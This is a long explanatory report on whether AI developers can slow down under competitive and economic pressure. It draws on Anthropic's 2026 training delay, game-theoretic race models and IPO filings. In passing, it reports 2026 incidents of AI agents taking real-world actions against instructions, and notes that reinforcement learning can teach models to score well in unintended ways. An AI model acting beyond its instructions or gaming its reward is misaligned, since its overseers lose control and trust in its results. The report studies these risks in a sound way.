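# Economic pressure and whether AI developers can slow down for safety

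## What it means for an AI developer to slow down

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its shares had begun trading publicly eleven days earlier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the time to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human values and intentions.

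Anthropic is one of a few frontier developers, also called labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A slowdown is any deliberate choice by such a company to advance capability later than it could have. A company can therefore slow down and still be moving faster than it was a year ago. Anthropic may be an example. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked at Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

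The definition also makes slowdowns hard to check from outside. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and predicts that they won't see the day training starts either. That prediction may be too strong, because Anthropic has begun to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are supposed to get access similar to an employee's. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far given evaluators less access than that.

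The main American developers get their money in quite different ways:

- Anthropic sells Claude largely to businesses and software developers, and raised $81 billion from its stock market listing.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lives on customers' payments and private investors; its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not list its shares in 2026, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported.
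- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.
- Meta likewise pays for its AI work out of advertising, on Facebook and Instagram.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and gets its money through it.

China also has frontier developers, including Alibaba, an e-commerce group, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

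### The stages of building a model

A frontier model goes through roughly four stages, and a company can hold back at any of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts as a huge array of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. This occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months. A company can slow down at this stage by starting late, interrupting the run or making it smaller than it could afford. One reason to wait is that someone could steal the weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

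The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) describes as learning by trial and error. The developer gives the model tasks in an artificial setting, called an environment, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, but so do some problems, because a model can learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended. When agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI took real-world actions against instructions in 2026, both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem. A developer can stop using particular environments and keep the rest running. Anthropic paused its higher-risk ones for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

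Companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers often use new models this way to advance their own AI research. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build more capable ones, which then help build the next. A company can limit who uses a new model, or what they use it for. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic did so with one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

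Release is the last stage and the only one the public can observe directly. A company can slow down at this stage by delaying the release or by giving selected customers access first.

### Four kinds of slowdown

In a release hold, the company temporarily keeps a finished model from the public or from most customers. In a training pause, it stops training a model or postpones the start. These are easy to confuse. Anthropic gained six weeks from a pretraining pause, but Johnson's article opens by attributing them to a pause in the release of its latest model. The release hold was a separate decision with no stated end date. Anthropic would lift it once its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, were good enough.

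Holding back a model's release costs the developer sales but leaves it free to use the model itself. A release hold therefore addresses most of the risk that criminals will misuse the model, but does almost nothing about the risk that the model will speed up work on an even more capable successor.

A company can also move staff or computing power from making models more capable to making them safer. Anthropic said in November that it was moving more than 100 technical employees in this way, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, defines "pacing" as a similar shift, in which policy pushes computing power and talent out of risky work and into applications or other research once automated AI research passes a danger threshold.

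Limits on speed let work continue but cap how fast one advance can lead to the next. Under a rule it has adopted as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Another proposal would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

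Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much time each of these measures would gain. In the model, a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, delayed the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

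These numbers warrant a good deal of caution because they are medians of very wide distributions, Lifland thinks the pretraining figure is a little too low, and his group campaigns for a much longer slowdown than Anthropic's. The ordering is more believable than the sizes because it has a plain mechanism behind it. When a company postpones one large training run, its researchers and existing models keep working and can recover some of the lost time afterwards. Amodei says this in a footnote, though he adds that Anthropic will recover far from all of it. A waiting period, by contrast, interrupts the loop in which each new model helps build the next.

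Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is measuring lost market position and Lifland is measuring time gained before a danger arrives. A slowdown can therefore put a developer well behind its competitors while adding very little safety.

### Alone, on condition, or under a common rule

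An AI developer practices unilateral restraint when it slows down whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic did in November. Under conditional restraint, it promises to slow down only if named rivals do too. Anthropic proposed something close to this in mid-2026, when, according to Fudan University, it called for the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown or pause. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

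A common rule binds every competitor at once, by law or by enforceable agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for such a rule in the United States. The simplest is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.

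Amodei's plan uses more than one of these forms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he committed Anthropic alone to embedded evaluators, then asked for coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments. He also said that pacing does not mean halting training. He acknowledges that the plan has a limit, because if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers that have not slowed will pass them. Even an American law that set a common rule for American companies would look like unilateral restraint to a Chinese developer.

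### Why companies may race when they would rather not

Two separate problems can make a company go faster than it should, and they call for different remedies.

The first is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a recall of some 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A buyer may pay more for good brakes, but a pedestrian whom the car might hit has no part in the sale. Unless law or public anger makes the manufacturer bear the pedestrian's loss, it will tend to spend too little on preventing such accidents. A serious AI accident could likewise fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developer, so even a developer with no competitors would be tempted to spend too little on prevention.

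The other is a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. In this case the companies end up being less cautious than they themselves want to be. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each go slowly or race. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting profit, market position and any harm the company itself would suffer from a disaster.

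| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going slowly and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A by 1 whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side is greedy, careless or mistaken about the risk.

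Now suppose a company that races against a slow rival gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers leave it or a court makes it pay for the harm it causes.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B goes slowly, A now does best by going slowly too, so both going slowly is stable. Both racing is also stable, because a company that slows down alone still drops from 1 to 0. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

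In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely B is to go slowly. If that probability is *p*, going slowly is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so going slowly is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, going slowly is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 1, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

How to get two companies to slow down depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to slow down if the other does is worth very little, because each company would gain by breaking it. The remedy is a common rule with penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each company wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other will. Inspectors who can confirm that the other has slowed down might then be enough, and a company that slows down first may lead the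 other to follow.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to something in the tables. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside is the 3 that both companies get from going slowly, and shared downside is the poor result when both race. Low advantage means that a company gains little from racing against a slow rival, which is the payoff that changed between the tables. Low exposure means that a company loses little if it slows down alone. If the payoff for slowing down alone rises from 0 to 0.5 in the stag hunt, going slowly becomes A's better choice once A thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same, down from one-half.

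Statements by the companies' leaders don't show which of the two games they are playing, because in both games a company prefers that everybody go slowly and will sincerely say so. Berkowitz reports that on 12 September 2026, leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace, or Amodei's case for one, within nine hours. Either game would predict these endorsements. The telling evidence would be what a company does once it knows that its rivals have slowed down.

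Real competition involves more companies than the two in a two-by-two table, so a single determined racer can spoil a stag hunt for the others. The companies also compete repeatedly, which helps them cooperate, because one that breaks an understanding this year can expect its rivals to respond next year. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this effect by making the race more like a game played once.

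### Economic pressure in both directions

The payoffs come largely from economic pressure, most of which discourages delay. A company that arrives first can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and can secure scarce chips and researchers before others do. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they simply assume that being first is worth at least a moderate amount. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to examine that assumption more closely.

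Some economic pressures discourage recklessness. Buyers may avoid a product they think is unsafe, injured people can sue, and an accident can lead to regulation of the whole industry. Like AI developers, drug companies gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that law and the market have made drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

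Amodei believes a company can strengthen this side of the pressure by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says that, almost without fail, the other companies then took more interest in that practice, though this is his own recollection and he gives no figures. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Thezvi objects on this ground that rivals feel pressure to copy the good practice and to catch up with the leader's model at the same time.

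The usual pressures against recklessness have some known weaknesses when applied to AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't reward safer ones. Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company and its insurers can pay. A company concerned only with profit would therefore give too little weight to catastrophes that exceed that limit, which the proposed slowdowns are chiefly meant to prevent.

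## Why a race rewards speed over safety

The reward for racing in the payoff tables above is an assumption, and the numbers are invented. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of AI races to work out where such a reward could come from and how much safety a company would give up to get it.

### Cutting safety to protect a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

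Each team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*, and suppose the leader has chosen safety *s*. The follower has two options:

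- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a safe AI in the leader's hands is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to a shade under *s* − *D*. It then wins, and gets a safe result with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so this option is worth *s* − *D*.

The follower does not try to overtake the leader as long as *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. A leader that is certain to win wants its AI to be as safe as possible, so it sets *s* at that limit. Its safety is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* exceeds 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

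Suppose the lead is 0.2. If *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* = 0.4, its safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The follower would then get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it has no reason to try. Once *e* falls to 0.2, the leader can choose total safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

In this model, the leader gives up safety only because the follower could overtake it, though the follower never does. A company may therefore lower its standards because of a rival that never gets ahead. A longer lead makes the leader safer, and extra teams tend to shorten the lead. If *e* = 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

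Oddly, more information can make disaster more likely in the model. In an example with two teams and *e* = 1 again, capabilities range from 0 to 2, so skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose total safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, it is 42%, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

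That ranking can change. With *e* = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. The risk is lowest in every case when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but companies can hardly stay that ignorant when they constantly test their own models and can buy access to each other's.

### What a month's lead is worth

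In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can trade safety directly for speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) holds safety effort constant and works out how fast competing labs would choose to go. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field.

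In a model of the race, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe happens, each lab has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee a win.

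Slower development is less dangerous in this model because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. A year of their work cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. If all three racing labs delayed by one more month, cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

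Whether a lab wants that month depends on what it gains by finishing a month sooner:

1. It gets its money earlier. At Gan's interest rate of 3% a year, this is worth 0.25% of what the lab expects to have at the end.
2. It improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5%.
3. Against this total of 2.75%, it sets the extra danger. One lab speeding up alone adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add together, and the lab counts only its own losses from that hazard.

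So a lab keeps speeding up until a third of the hazard at stake in a month equals 2.75%, so the whole hazard equals 8.25%. Gan splits the 8.25% into 0.25% for discounting (the preference for earlier money), 0.5% for the hazard each lab ignores because it falls on the other labs, and 7.5% for the contest over the prize.

A common rule here sets one research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff. Under this rule, discounting is the only reason to hurry, because no lab's odds of winning the prize change if every lab arrives a month earlier. The rule also accounts for all of the hazard. A month of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. The threshold for racing labs is 33 times higher.

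| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

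The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the risk drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average over both orders is 65%, so quoting the 91% alone overstates the contest's role. The shares differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as though everything it gains from speed, including the better odds of the prize, were three times as large.

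### More labs, open findings and one careful lab

In the same set-up, adding labs makes each one race harder. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Gan assumes here that a constant amount of hazard is divided among the labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

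Publication has the opposite effect, at least in an ideal form. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs equally, so each lab would weigh the full hazard it added against its own gain. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Gan cautions that the effect is limited in practice, because a delay before publication restores part of the head start, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The last of these is a serious gap, because he leaves foreign labs out of the model.

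His calculations for one lab slowing down alone are the most relevant to unilateral restraint. Before any lab slows down, all three are at 50% and the risk is 75%.

| Research share of the careful lab | What its two rivals then choose | Risk if only this lab slows down | Risk if a common rule sets the same share | Part of the common rule's risk reduction achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
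| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. That is a lot for one company, but a common rule would lower the risk by 69 points. The lab's two rivals also slow down somewhat, because they have less to gain from outrunning a lab that is far behind.

However, Gan shows that when one lab becomes slightly more cautious, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the value each lab keeps anyway. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value, and below that threshold rivals speed up. His main case is exactly at the threshold, so rivals would not respond to a small change.

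Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful on this point in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) According to their university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), rivals should slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully. It matters that the commitment is convincing, because a rival has little reason to respond to a promise that the firm can withdraw next month.

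### What Gan's numbers rest on

The 18 months is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the 75% probability of catastrophe, the number of labs, and a 40% probability of catastrophe under strict safety regulation. These are the group's judgments, and Gan calls them illustrative. He also assumed, among other things, that labs put half of their computing power into capability research, that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and that computing power doubles every six months. Then he solved for how decisive the contest would have to be for racing labs to choose that share for capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if real labs race for the reasons in the model, but it can't show that the prize is what makes them race.

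The 69-month result is extreme because the common rule all but stops capability research and relies on growth in computing power, which reaches nearly 2,900-fold over that time. In a more realistic version, where the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, labs spend 7.7% on capability research and finish in 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe. Delay also helps only if safety research produces useful results in the meantime. Otherwise, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, so racing labs would not choose it and the common rule would not require it.

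The 75% figure is especially questionable. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although he argues that the figure for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. He therefore repeats the calculation at 25%. Racing is still faster than the common rule, but the difference in risk shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest explains 69% of that difference if he removes the contest first, 20% if he removes it second and 44% on average, so the hazard that labs ignore matters slightly more than the prize.

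Below about 11.8% the fit fails, because discounting and the ignored hazard are enough to push labs past 50% without any contest. It also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for that period run from 9 to 18 months. This is no comfort, since with a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and the same contest as before, the labs race at the 95% maximum. But it does mean that the split between the forces has little authority outside the scenario that Gan fitted it to. (His paper is a single-author working paper, and he discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and that he checked the output himself.)

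When Gan makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, the racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%. He therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, to lower risk somewhat without slowing anyone down.

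### When companies would slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it, so no lab can react to what another does. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms react to each other by speeding up, slowing down or pausing at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace *g*, between 0 (no progress) and 1 (as fast as a firm can race). Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

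A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If both firms hold themselves to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), since it loses some of its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the risk of disaster from racing:

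- If the risk is below the first cost, the firms race.
- If it lies between the two, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. This is the stag hunt of the previous section.
- If it is above the second cost, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In one example, the costs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Both firms would do better if they slowed down together. But if the rival always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down for a time and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The leader therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%.

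When the risk is low, firms earn more if they all race than if they all slow down, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. Society might still want them to, since the firms consider only their own lost profit, but that would require a rule imposed from outside. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If he meant it, he at least doesn't believe his company is in the low-risk case.

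Researchers disagree about whether greater danger makes firms more careful. The disagreement comes down to whether one company's restraint makes disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to deter racing, because each company faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it moves first or second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses does reduce the danger, so the size of the risk matters. Their assumption seems better for a lab at the front of the field, but the assumption that restraint makes no difference may be closer to the truth for a lab slightly behind two others.

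Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a related trap in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." The reasoning is the same, since a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe and so may as well try to win.

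The model also implies that limits on computing power, a common proposal, could backfire in a market with few firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but in such a market it can lower the risk of disaster because firms spend some of the extra on safety. An earlier race model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examines how subsidies for safety and the price of computing power affect firms' choices between speed and safety.

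### Knowing what a rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues warned that information makes races more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion when a firm can hide new models for a while before deploying them. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't undo after finding out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the delay. Below the middle range, no amount of openness leads to pacing, and well above it, pacing is stable however long the delay.

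The two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, teams learn how close their rivals are but choose only once, so they can't respond to each other's choices. In the newer one, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can punish it by racing if it isn't. A published benchmark score mostly shows how close a rival is. A slowdown could be supported by evidence that a rival is still holding back, such as an inspector's report that a training run has not started.

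*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. With perfect information, each firm stops no later than the point at which going further would not benefit it even if its rival stood still. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to go on. If each firm learns of the other's actions slowly enough, both may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

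The model also allows for a rival that will never stop. When trust is low, every outcome is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. At this level of trust, faster monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if monitoring gets faster still.

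### A race in the laboratory

Real companies may not calculate like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people run a simple race in pairs. In each round, participants chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved them forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

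The more often a participant chose unsafe development, the higher their private risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The setback counted only if the participant won or tied.

The effects the researchers had predicted did not appear. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a test of participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was imitation. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would do the same were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65%.

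The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had played safe, each step of a participant's lead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so those behind took more risks. But this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the participant had made an unsafe choice and the opponent had played safe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

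The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant was competing and no comparison group worked alone. It didn't include a disaster that hurts everyone, which is central to the models above. People playing a short game also don't answer to a board, investors, lawyers or safety staff, who could make a company steadier than an individual or add to the pressure on it. The imitation plausibly carries over to companies, since managers watch their rivals closely too. This fits the idea that a company's willingness to be careful depends on what it has just seen others do.

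### What the models leave out

In all these models, each firm is a single decision-maker, without employees who might resign or safety staff who disagree with the sales department. Gan's model also leaves out any income labs earn from customers during takeoff, so a lab can neither run out of money by going slowly nor live comfortably off its existing products while it waits. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do earn profits along the way, but more capability always increases those profits, and the firms never lose customers because a product seems unsafe.

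In these race models, the only possible accident is a single, total disaster. They leave out smaller accidents, which developers can learn from and which can lead to lawsuits or new laws. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted against instructions were of this smaller kind. The models also treat safety and capability as separate activities. In practice, an AI system that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so some safety work slows developers down less than the models imply.

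The largest gap is the size of the reward. Armstrong and colleagues do not fix a value for *e*, nor do Fudenberg and Koh for *α* and *β*, and Gan set his figure of 7.5% a month to make labs choose the speed he had assumed. For a real company, that number represents the customers, staff and funding it would lose by arriving a month late.

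## What a delay costs, and which economic forces favour caution

Anthropic's move to the stock market makes it possible to estimate that number for one company. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus (S-1), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Nearly a third of the 335 pages list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long lists are normal in a prospectus because investors may sue over a risk the company left out. A warning there shows that Anthropic considers an event possible, but not how likely it considers it, so the accounts and contracts are firmer evidence.

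### From a late model to lost sales

Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' use of Claude, and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft in which Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." The company kept up that cadence in September, releasing a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier.

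Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. A business that comes to prefer a rival's model can send its work there. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, but two customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue. Many people believe the two are SpaceX and Microsoft, which also sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it. If they spend similar amounts, losing either would cost Anthropic about a tenth of its revenue.

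Anthropic's 2026 revenue offers some evidence that growth slows when customers are unimpressed by new models. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of about 147%. In the third it reached $16.96 billion, an increase of 47%, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to quality, because users disliked three successive Opus models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions a problem with data retention on another model and claims that demand dips in summer. Growth of 147% a quarter could hardly have lasted, so the models probably explain only part of the slowdown.

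How soon a delay hurts a company depends on what it delays. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of that went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has. If it postpones a training run, it can therefore rent some of the idle chips to customers.

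A training pause might raise a company's income in the weeks it lasts if the company uses the freed computing to serve customers. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in those six months and spent $2.38 billion on the computing that served its customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar spent. Extra capacity probably wouldn't bring in as much per dollar. The pause costs the company money months later, when the next model is late. A release hold costs it money immediately, because it has already paid to train the model and can't yet sell it.

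### Bills that fall due anyway

A delay would be cheaper if Anthropic could cut its spending at the same time, but it mostly can't, because it has signed long contracts for far more computing power than it uses now.

News outlets have published very different totals for these contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried Reuters' figure from a confidential draft, and The New Republic gave the Wall Street Journal's figure of $475 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic then blacked out the overall total in its public filing of 26 October. Journalists therefore added up separate deals. MarketWatch got $807 billion and Tom's Hardware about $800 billion, while Fortune's figure, relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, was much lower. In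 November Anthropic gave its own total, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports as $900.9 billion.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of which Anthropic can't cancel |
| $518 billion | Spending with six partners over about a decade; Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity |
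| $542–567 billion | $417 billion in agreements with computing providers, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| About $800 billion | Journalists' own sums; MarketWatch's version mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on 10 November for purchase commitments and leases, much of it running to 2045 |

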